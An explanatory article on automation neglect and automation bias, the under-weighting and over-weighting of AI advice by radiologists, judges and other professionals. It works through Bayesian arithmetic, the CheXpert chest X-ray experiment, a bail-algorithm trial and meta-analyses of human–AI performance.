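# Automation neglect: how professionals under-use and over-use AI advice, and what this does to productivity

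## What it means to under-use or over-use an AI's advice

Automation neglect is the tendency to give an automated system's output too little weight when combining it with one's own judgement. The opposite tendency, giving the output too much weight, is automation bias. Both can limit how much artificial intelligence (AI) improves or speeds up skilled work. A doctor or a judge usually makes the final decision, so an accurate AI improves that decision only as far as the person uses its advice well.

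Suppose a radiologist sees a cloudy patch on one lung in a chest X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a patch can be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but this patient's notes mention no cough, and without a cough cancer becomes more likely. The radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%. An AI that has processed only the image puts it at 80%.

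The radiologist would ignore whatever the AI extracted from the image by staying at 20%, and would ignore the patient's lack of a cough by moving all the way to 80%. With a few more facts, we can calculate how far the radiologist should move.

### The arithmetic of changing one's mind

A 20% probability of pneumonia means one chance that the patient has it for every four that the patient doesn't, or odds of 0.25. The AI's 80% corresponds to odds of 4.

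The radiologist can take the 80% at face value only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that about eighty of every hundred patients who get an output of 80% have pneumonia. Suppose that it is, and that a third of all patients who come for this kind of X-ray have pneumonia. The odds of pneumonia were then 0.5 before anyone looked at the image, and the AI's output raises them to 4. This factor of eight is the likelihood ratio, which means that an output of 80% is eight times as common among patients with pneumonia as among patients without it. The likelihood ratio separates what the AI adds from how common pneumonia is, which the radiologist already knew and should not count again.

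If the AI's mistakes are independent of the radiologist's, the radiologist's odds of 0.25 can be multiplied by eight for the AI's output, which gives odds of 2, or a probability of 67%. Statisticians often use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because they can then add instead of multiplying. In this case, −1.39 for the radiologist's view plus 2.08 for the AI's output gives 0.69, where zero would mean an even chance.

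Addition makes it easy to say what "too little weight" means. Agarwal and colleagues use a formula that goes back to a 1980 model by Grether:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × (own log-odds)

Someone who combines the two correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger than *d*. If the radiologist keeps full weight on the first opinion (*d* = 1) but gives the AI half the proper weight (*b* = 0.5), the answer is 41% instead of 67%. If the radiologist gives the AI one and a half times the proper weight (*b* = 1.5), the answer is 85%.

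Under-use and over-use should be judged by how much evidence the AI's output actually provides, which may differ from what it would provide if the number on the screen were accurate. Suppose the AI is overconfident, and only 60 of every 100 patients it scores at 80% have pneumonia. The likelihood ratio drops from eight to three, and the correct estimate drops to 43%. A radiologist who estimates 41% would be almost exactly right, though a colleague who trusts the display would think them stubborn.

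Multiplying the odds can also mislead when the AI and the radiologist rely on the same evidence. Suppose the radiologist had also arrived at 80%, from the same cloudy patch. Multiplying odds of 4 by eight gives 32, or 97%. But if the AI found nothing in the image that the radiologist had not already seen, its agreement adds no information and the answer should stay at 80%. Treating the two assessments as independent evidence when they overlap is a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. It is a separate error from giving the AI the wrong weight, and a person can make both.

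### Habits of weighting and single decisions

The weight a person gives to advice describes a habit across many cases, but much of the research counts single decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) follows this literature in defining over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

Researchers have counted over-reliance in two ways. Suppose a person gives a wrong answer, sees the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. The older method counts this as over-reliance because the final answer matches bad advice. A newer method, which Raees and Papangelis trace to 2023, excludes it because the advice didn't change the answer. It counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's and one of the two was right. The newer method shows more about the effect of the advice, but it requires a record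 of the person's first answer, which ordinary workplaces seldom keep.

Many authors also use "automation bias" loosely for any acceptance of bad advice. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The loose usage confuses a single case with a habit, since a person can accept one piece of bad advice and still under-use advice in general.

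The radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight can commit both under-reliance and over-reliance through the same habit. Suppose this radiologist treats for pneumonia whenever the probability exceeds 50%. The first patient, at 41%, goes untreated, which is under-reliance if that patient has pneumonia. For the next patient, the radiologist's own estimate is 40% and the AI's output is again 80%. Half-weighting now gives 65%, so the radiologist treats, which is over-reliance if this patient doesn't have pneumonia. A perfect reasoner would have made the same mistake, because full weight would have given 84%. A count of how often people accept an AI's errors therefore can't alone establish that they trust it too much.

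But people sometimes accept advice even when they have the information to reject it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task that involved watching gauges and following a map. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and were told that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Over 100 events, the aid failed to prompt them six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this and later experiments, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a gauge or map on the same screen showed the correct information.

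Yet these students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Underestimating a system's reliability is different from giving its advice a low weight in the formula, so the experiment does not prove automation neglect. It does show that people who underrate an aid in general can still wrongly follow it in a particular case. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because it helped on the many events where it was right.

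Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related trial in which pilots behaved much like the students in the laboratory. On simulated flights, virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Evidence of this kind on working professionals is scarce. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers.

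### What makes a task judgement-heavy

In the flight simulator, the gauges showed who was right. Doctors and parole boards rarely have such a direct check, and their work relies on judgement partly because the truth is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues note that most chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for instance, shows up only on imaging, in surgery or at autopsy. To score their participants, they had to average the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists. In such a field, "accuracy" means agreement with a panel of good experts who can be wrong.

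Feedback is also late or missing, and the decision itself often determines whether it comes. A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious orders no further test, so nobody finds out about the disease the radiologist missed. A parole board never learns whether a prisoner it kept inside would have reoffended. Experts in this position have little chance to learn from experience how often the AI was right when they disagreed with it, which they would need to know to weight its advice properly.

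Experts also have contextual information, meaning facts about a case that the AI lacks, such as the missing cough. For the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied, this included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which privacy law and practical obstacles make hard to use in training an AI. Contextual information is the best reason to keep an expert involved. It also makes misuse hard to detect from outside, because the entry in the file is the same whether a radiologist disregarded the AI's output because of the patient's history or out of stubbornness.

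### Where the concepts come from

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas before computers existed. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point or none on each of 21 factors and added up the points to predict who would violate parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares Burgess's results with those of two prison psychiatrists. Burgess's sum was correct for 86% of the men it classed as unlikely to violate parole, and the psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they classed that way. Among men classed as likely violators, the sum was correct for 51% and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the sum produced a prediction for everyone.

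In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician using informal judgement or a statistical rule predicts better, given the same data and a short list of possible outcomes. The rule was seldom worse and often better. Later reviews had similar results. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, mechanical methods were clearly better than clinicians in 46%, about as good in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

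Meehl anticipated the clinicians' best reply, which is that they may know something the statistical rule leaves out. An actuarial table may show that a certain professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg will predict otherwise. Meehl accepted the point, but answered that clinicians who claim to spot such exceptions should have their predictions scored like everybody else's. Recht objects that this way of scoring nearly decides the contest in advance. If only the average success rate counts, and both sides use the same recorded data, the best possible predictor is almost by definition a statistical rule. The clinicians did lose, but Recht's objection limits what their loss proves, since experts at work often have data that the rule lacks. Meehl also compared clinicians with the rule, which is different from asking what clinicians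 do once they have seen the rule's answer. Engineers were the first to study that second question.

By the 1990s, autopilots and alarms had made it urgent to understand how people use automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads operators to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is "neglect or underutilization". Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people working alongside it.

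They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are common when faults are rare, even if the alarm is good. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and the alarm is fifty times as likely to sound with the fault as without it. The odds of a fault when it sounds are still only about 0.05, so about nineteen alarms in twenty are false. A crew that grows sceptical of this alarm is right that most of its warnings are false. Disuse in this sense describes only behaviour, so part of it may be justified, whereas automation neglect is by definition a mistake.

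Skitka and her colleagues then provided experimental evidence of misuse by showing that people with an aid missed events that people without one caught. For some years, automation bias got most of the attention because people worried about complacent operators.

In the first version of the radiology paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) took the term "automation bias" from the aviation literature and defined it as giving an AI's predictions too much weight. They called the opposite error, giving them too little weight, "automation neglect". The radiologists they studied made this second error. When shown the AI's predictions, the radiologists adjusted their assessments towards them, but not far enough, and on average their diagnoses did not improve. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues linked this to earlier experiments on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to follow an algorithm's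 recommendations.

### The order of work

A hospital considering the AI can use it in two basic ways. Under assistance, a radiologist sees the AI's output and then decides. Under automation, the AI's output is final and no radiologist reviews the case. To choose between them, the hospital first needs to compare the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the radiologist does better with the AI than without it, that is augmentation. Synergy requires the pair to beat the AI alone as well. Suppose the radiologist gets 70 out of 100 cases right, the AI 85 and the pair 78. There is augmentation but no synergy, and on accuracy alone the hospital would do better with automation.

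When the pair falls short like this, the next step is to find out how much weight the radiologist gives the AI and whether both are reading the same evidence. Uncritical acceptance needs separate tests, since an average weight can hide it. The step after that is to identify the causes, because a person who distrusts the AI needs a different remedy from one who has misunderstood its output. The same questions apply when an AI writes a report or a legal argument instead of giving a probability, but the answers are harder to measure.

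Once the hospital knows whether its radiologists under-use or over-use the AI's advice, it can decide which cases should go to the AI, which to the radiologist and which to both. For the cases that go to both, it can change the display, the training or the incentives. After deployment, it can also use the record of decisions, including every override (a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation). The hospital can estimate productivity only at the end, because productivity depends on how people use the AI as well as on how accurate the AI is.

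## Comparing the expert, the AI and the two together

A comparison of the radiologist alone, the AI alone and the two together is more useful if it also includes a statistical formula that combines the radiologist's own opinion with the AI's as accurately as possible. The formula's accuracy shows how much room there is for improvement. If the formula does no better than the AI alone, the radiologist's opinion adds nothing to the AI's, and even perfect use of the advice would only match the AI. If it does much better than the radiologist with AI, the radiologist is not using all the information in the two opinions.

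Many researchers don't include the AI alone in the comparison, which can make AI assistance look successful even when the AI does better without people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time without help and 69% with an AI's prediction, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. A website that followed the AI would have made fewer mistakes without taking up anyone's time.

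Cabrera and colleagues ran the same experiment with photographs of birds. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. This is synergy, whereas the hotel reviews showed only augmentation. Yet the AI improved people's scores more on the hotel reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points). A researcher who measured only that improvement would have concluded that people and AI worked better together on the hotel reviews, where the two together scored lower than the AI alone.

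Augmentation can still be the right goal where the law requires a person to decide, or where a person catches rare but very serious errors. Even then, comparing the accuracy of the AI alone with that of the person and AI together shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring a person.

### The radiology experiment

Agarwal and colleagues took all four measurements with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each possible finding on a list.

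The radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This design separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the history and shows whether having one changes how useful the other is. For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the space around it).

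Before starting, the participants read how the AI had performed against radiologists in earlier research, looked at fifty example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues had the same radiologists work both with and without AI. Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required a very large number of them, at roughly $10 per patient. The researchers also wanted to see how the AI changed a radiologist's mind about a particular patient, which meant showing the same X-ray twice, and the radiologist might remember it. They used three designs because no single one solved every problem.

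Most of the participants, 159 of them, read fifteen patients under each of the four conditions, in random order. They never saw a patient twice, so they had no earlier reading to remember, but there is also no record of what the same radiologist would have thought of the same patient without the AI. Another 33 radiologists, at the VinMec hospitals in Vietnam, read the same sixty patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. Their readings allow that comparison if two weeks was long enough to forget the earlier session. It seems to have been, because the radiologists moved towards the AI's predictions in the session where they saw them, but earlier predictions had no detectable effect in a later session.

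The last 35 radiologists read fifty patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it, so they couldn't have remembered the AI's predictions during the first reading. But a second look at an X-ray might change a diagnosis even without AI. The three designs gave similar results, so neither memory nor a second look is likely to explain them.

### What the area under the curve measures

A cautious radiologist who flags almost every X-ray will catch most disease but raise many false alarms, and one who flags very few will do the reverse. Either may be better at telling sick patients from healthy ones, so a fair comparison has to separate this ability from caution.

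Suppose a radiologist estimates the probability of pneumonia at 70% and 40% for two patients who have it, and at 50%, 20% and 10% for three who don't. Treating everyone above 60% means treating one of the two sick patients and none of the healthy ones. Lowering the cut-off to 30% means treating both sick patients, but also one of the three healthy ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible cut-off, with the share of sick patients treated on the vertical axis and the share of healthy patients treated on the horizontal axis.

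The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has six possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the sick patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the radiologist halved every probability, the AUC would stay at 0.83, though the probabilities would be far too low. An AI with a high AUC can therefore still be badly calibrated.

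### No average gain from the AI

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's own estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, which would beat 86% of them. So the radiologists had some information that the AI missed, but even combining the two ideally would have improved only modestly on the AI alone. The AI beat 89% of radiologists at detecting atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), but only 42% at detecting edema (fluid in the lungs).

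To measure how the AI affected radiologists' accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues calculated each radiologist's error as the distance between the probability they gave and the correct answer, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. A radiologist who puts the chance of a finding at 20% has an error of 0.8 if the patient has it and 0.2 if not. When radiologists had only the X-ray, their average error was 0.226.

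Showing radiologists the AI's predictions changed this error by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. There was no detectable improvement, and the margin of error allows one of at most about 2%. Showing them the clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4.0%. The AI's predictions also added about six seconds, or 4%, to the 154 seconds that radiologists otherwise spent on an X-ray.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, they took them into account, and the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%.

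The radiologists moved towards the AI's better predictions but did no better on average, because the predictions helped on some cases and hurt on others. They did better with the AI's prediction than without it when it gave a probability close to zero, meaning that the finding was very likely absent, but worse when the probability was in the middle of the range.

Suppose a radiologist estimates the probability of disease for two healthy patients. For the first, the radiologist starts at 25%, sees the AI's estimate of 5% and moves to 15%, which reduces the error by ten percentage points. For the second, the radiologist starts at 5%, sees the AI's estimate of 45% and moves to 15%, which increases the error by ten points. The radiologist moved towards the AI's estimate both times, but the average error is unchanged.

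Sorting the cases by the radiologist's own confidence gives a similar result. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

Extra evidence cannot, on average, make someone less accurate if they combine evidence correctly, because they would give no weight to a prediction that added nothing. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that the radiologists were combining the evidence incorrectly. Their estimates point to both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

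### Which radiologists gain

The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, and about 48% did better with it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 of the participants to look for predictors of who gained. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict this, and accuracy without the AI did not predict it reliably. The accuracy of the AI's own prediction did make a clear difference.

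Researchers can wrongly conclude that weak radiologists benefit most from AI if they use the same cases to measure both skill and improvement. A radiologist who happens to read a batch of X-rays badly will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without help. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong relationship between skill and improvement, but it was no longer significant when they used separate patients. A hospital that gave the AI to whoever had the worst month could overestimate its benefit for the same reason.

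Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists, also keeping the cases separate. He compared radiologists on two traits: how often they were right without AI, and how closely their average confidence matched that accuracy. When the other trait was equal, radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate or if their confidence was closer to their accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would increase the gain.

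Martin's analysis also shows that the result depends on the measure. He counted a radiologist as right whenever the radiologist and the expert panel were on the same side of 50%, over fifteen findings instead of two. By this count, accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Agarwal and colleagues found no gain on nearly the same set of findings when they measured the distance from the correct answer.

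Simple accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the findings are rare. Someone who answered "absent" every time would score higher than the radiologists did, but would miss every sick patient and have an AUC of 0.5.

### Setting a standard of truth

These results all depend on the panel of five chest radiologists whose average opinion served as the correct answer. They worked at Mount Sinai hospital in New York, each had at least ten years' experience, and they read all 324 cases with both the X-ray and the clinical history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. Averaging several experts' opinions removes many individual mistakes, and the US Food and Drug Administration often relies on similar panels when it evaluates medical AI.

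But the panel's members are also radiologists looking at the same images, so if the AI had detected a real sign of disease that radiologists generally overlook, the panel would have marked the AI wrong. Adding more radiologists would not fix this. The 50% cut-off also turns near-ties into firm answers. For the two broad findings, the panel's average was statistically distinguishable from 50% in only about 70% of cases. The panel had also seen the clinical history, which the AI had not, so the comparison somewhat disadvantaged the AI.

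Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with several other standards. Two of these replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, who had read the same cases without AI. The table shows changes in error compared with reading the X-ray alone, so a negative number is an improvement. The standard errors are all about 0.004.

| Standard of truth | Share of radiologists the AI beats | Change in error with AI | Change in error with clinical history |
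|---|---|---|---|
| Panel average above 50% (main standard) | 78% | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Panel average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 | −0.011 |
| Panel, clear cases only | 61% | +0.007 | −0.004 |
| Other participants, with clinical history | 43% | +0.008 | −0.014 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +0.019 | +0.003 |

The AI gives no clear benefit under any of these standards. In a further check, Agarwal and colleagues scored the radiologists against the panel's average probability without converting it to a yes or no. This produced the most favourable result for the AI, a fall in error of 0.006, or about 3%.

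The claim that the AI outperforms most radiologists is less certain. The AI does so when the Mount Sinai panel sets the standard, but it outperforms fewer than half of them when their peers set it. These data are not enough to determine which standard is more accurate, though the panel members were more specialised than the participants.

The benefit of clinical history disappears when the people who set the standard had not seen the history. The history may still be useful, but knowing that a patient has no cough cannot improve a radiologist's score against a standard based on the image alone. This kind of standard also explains at least part of the large loss from AI in the last row, because anything that moves a radiologist away from how colleagues read the image alone lowers the score.

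### Outcomes that nobody observes

Patients whom the radiologist dismissed get few further tests, so a hospital that relies on later outcomes instead of a panel cannot count how often the AI was right to flag them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone sees. A panel avoids the problem by reading every case.

In bail cases, no panel of experts can establish what a person would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem using bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. An algorithm scores the person's risk from age and nine facts about criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose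 the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation.

Randomising makes a comparison possible even though some outcomes are missing. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the algorithm, the judge releases 700 of them on a signature, of whom 560 behave well and 140 reoffend. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 570 behave well and 150 reoffend. The judge makes two kinds of mistake in each group, releasing people who reoffend and demanding bail from people who would have behaved well. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail demands directly, but because the groups are random, each contains about the same number of people, *N*, who would behave well if released. The judge therefore makes about *N* − 560 unnecessary bail demands without the algorithm and *N* − 570 with it.

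The total number of mistakes is 140 + *N* − 560 without the algorithm and 150 + *N* − 570 with it, which both equal *N* − 420. The algorithm evidently hasn't changed the judge's error rate, although the rate itself remains unknown. The calculation assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not find out whether the judge saw it.

In the real trial, too, the recommendations did not change the judge's error rate. The judge did pay some attention to them, since the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was shown, compared with 30.1% of those where it was not.

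No court let the algorithm decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The outcome shows which decision was right when the judge releases someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, but not when the judge demands bail and the algorithm recommended release. The range was still narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

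Assistance brought no measurable gain in Dane County or in the radiology experiment, but the two results call for different responses. CheXpert was better than most of the radiologists by the main standard, so they were wasting useful advice. The Dane County algorithm was worse than the judge, who was right to keep disagreeing with it. Telling these situations apart requires measuring the AI alone, as well as the experts with and without it.

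### How common the pattern is

Researchers use Hedges' *g* to combine results from tasks that are scored differently. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with AI that classified or predicted things. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone (no synergy, *g* = −0.23).

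People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI, which would fit the findings on birds and hotel reviews. Under-use of advice could also contribute to this pattern. People who move only part of the way towards a better AI's answer will usually still do worse than the AI, whereas people who are already better than the AI need only a little useful advice to beat both.

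The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as the radiologists did, combining people with AI led to losses (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as text or an image, the combination led to a gain of 0.19, but this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and was not distinguishable from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

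These averages may understate what people could achieve with practice. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. A typical participant did 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Synergy tended to be higher in the studies with feedback, but the evidence was tentative, and none of the studies had varied feedback experimentally. Berger and colleagues also note that synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent human and AI judgements. So the two sets of judgements often contain information worth combining, but it is difficult to get people to combine it themselves.

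Studies of generative AI, which produces text and images, show the same pattern as the earlier review. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature, select the studies and extract the numbers, and will keep updating the results. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

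The figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 effect sizes. Of the 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI, just 54 had a usable measurement of the AI alone, and those 54 may not be typical. Removing outliers reduces the loss to −0.20, which is still statistically significant. The benchmark is the better of two noisy averages, which makes it slightly too high when people and AI are closely matched, so part of the loss may be a statistical artefact.

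People gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were. They also gained more when they and the AI did different parts of the work. Dividing the work was also associated with better results relative to the stronger of the two alone. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 review. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways.

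The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, since smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The AI agents could also have made mistakes. When a different company's model rechecked samples of thirty papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no errors in the extracted numbers. The synthesis covers only peer-reviewed work, so most of its AI systems are older than the ones people now use, and a stronger AI raises the benchmark that the combination has to beat.

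The results also vary widely between experiments. In both 2026 comparisons, over 90% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so a hospital cannot assume that its own radiologists and AI will resemble the average.

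## Measuring how much weight experts give the AI

The radiologists in the experiment moved towards the AI's predictions, but whether they moved far enough depends on how much evidence those predictions provided. To measure this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the Grether equation to the radiologists' answers. In this equation, the final log-odds equal *b* times the log of the AI's likelihood ratio plus *d* times the radiologist's own log-odds. Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and so counts each piece of evidence exactly once.

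A radiologist shows automation neglect when *b* is below *d*, and automation bias when *b* is above *d*. A radiologist with both weights at 0.5 shows neither, but reacts too weakly to all evidence and gives answers too close to 50%.

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 30% chance of it, a well-calibrated AI gives 90%, and their errors are independent. The AI's output raises the odds from 0.25 to 9, a likelihood ratio of 36. The logarithm of that ratio is 3.584, and the radiologist's own log-odds are −0.847. Adding them gives 2.737, or a probability of 94%. This is higher than either estimate because both are above the 20% base rate, so both are evidence for the finding.

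Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. With those weights, the radiologist's log-odds are 0.932 − 0.746 = 0.186, which is a probability of 55%. If the hospital treats patients whose probability is above 60%, this patient goes untreated.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that a radiologist whose only error is giving the AI too little weight (*b* below 1, with *d* equal to 1) can expect to decide at least as well with the AI as without it. Such a radiologist adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes the decision, giving it full weight would have changed it too. A radiologist with automation bias can adjust too far and reverse a decision that was right. Underweighting alone therefore can't explain why the AI's predictions made the radiologists worse on some cases, which is one reason to also test for signal dependence neglect.

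### Estimating the weights from pairs of readings

The equation needs three numbers for every case: the radiologist's final log-odds, the radiologist's own log-odds and the log of the AI's likelihood ratio. Agarwal and colleagues took the first two from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI, which gave 11,420 pairs of probabilities. They treated probabilities below 5% as 5% and those above 95% as 95%, because the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.

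Researchers have to estimate the likelihood ratio because the number the AI displays may overstate or understate the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the log of this ratio equals the log-odds of the finding given both the AI's output and the radiologist's information, minus the log-odds given the radiologist's information alone. The second term can be calculated from the probability the radiologist gives without the AI.

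For the first part, Agarwal and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The trees predicted the expert panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities, the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the radiologist's identity. Each patient's prediction came from trees trained on other patients, so the trees couldn't have memorised the verdict. This method assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything the radiologist saw that is related to the AI's output.

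The unaided readings are also noisy. A radiologist who estimates 30% today might estimate 40% for the same X-ray in two weeks, without seeing any AI advice. This noise usually makes the estimate of *d* too low, because some of the variation in the unaided reading is unrelated to what the radiologist believed when the AI was on the screen.

Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this by using other radiologists' readings of the same patient as instruments. An instrument is a variable related to the quantity of interest but not to the noise in its measurement. Other radiologists' readings can serve this purpose because they reflect the same cloudy patch but not one colleague's lapse of attention. The method then chooses *b* and *d* to make the part the equation doesn't explain as uncorrelated with the instruments as possible. The J-statistic measures how much correlation remains, so a lower number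 means a better fit.

### What the estimates show

Agarwal and colleagues compared three versions of the equation, each with a different assumption about how much radiologists account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

| Overlap that radiologists take into account | *b* | *d* | J-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: they treat the AI's output as independent evidence | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
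| Overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Overlap across all the patient's findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

The version with no allowance for overlap fits best, and statistical tests reject the other two in its favour. But *b* is well below *d* in all three, so the evidence for automation neglect doesn't depend on which version is used.

The size of the neglect is less certain. A different estimation method gave the same estimates for the best-fitting version (*b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88), but in the version with overlap across all findings it changed *b* from 0.53 to −0.01. Pooling all the findings for which the AI gives a probability left *b* at 0.26 and raised *d* to 1.07.

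The most awkward check concerns the radiologists' calibration. The main estimates use a radiologist's stated probability of 30% without adjustment, even if the finding is present in only 15% of the cases that radiologist rates at 30%. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after adjusting the radiologists' unaided probabilities to match how often the findings were present. In the best-fitting version, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64.

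They regard their results as robust to this change, and *b* is still the smaller weight. But the two weights are now nearly equal and both far below 1, which describes people who react too weakly to evidence in general, with little special reluctance towards the AI. The adjusted version fits poorly (its J-statistic is 93), so it is no better a guide than the original. Still, it makes 0.26 an unreliable basis for predicting how much a hospital would gain if its radiologists stopped neglecting the AI's advice.

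Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the weights for each radiologist, pulling the individual estimates towards the average to reduce the effect of chance, and found that they varied around the overall estimates. They plot the distributions of *b* and *d* separately, so the plots don't show how many radiologists have a *b* above their own *d*. A hospital could have some radiologists with automation bias even if its radiologists show automation neglect on average.

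### Weight of advice

Few workplaces can collect paired readings and a panel's verdict on every case. A simpler measure, the weight of advice, requires only a person's first answer, the advice and their final answer. It is the distance the person's answer moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice.

The weight of advice measures how far people move toward the AI's estimate, but judging whether they moved far enough also requires knowing the correct answer. The radiologist who starts at 30%, sees the AI's 90% and ends at 55% has moved 25 points out of 60, a weight of about 0.42. The correct answer was 94%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.07, so even a radiologist who simply adopted the AI's number would have moved too little. If the AI had found nothing that the radiologist hadn't already seen, the correct weight would have been zero.

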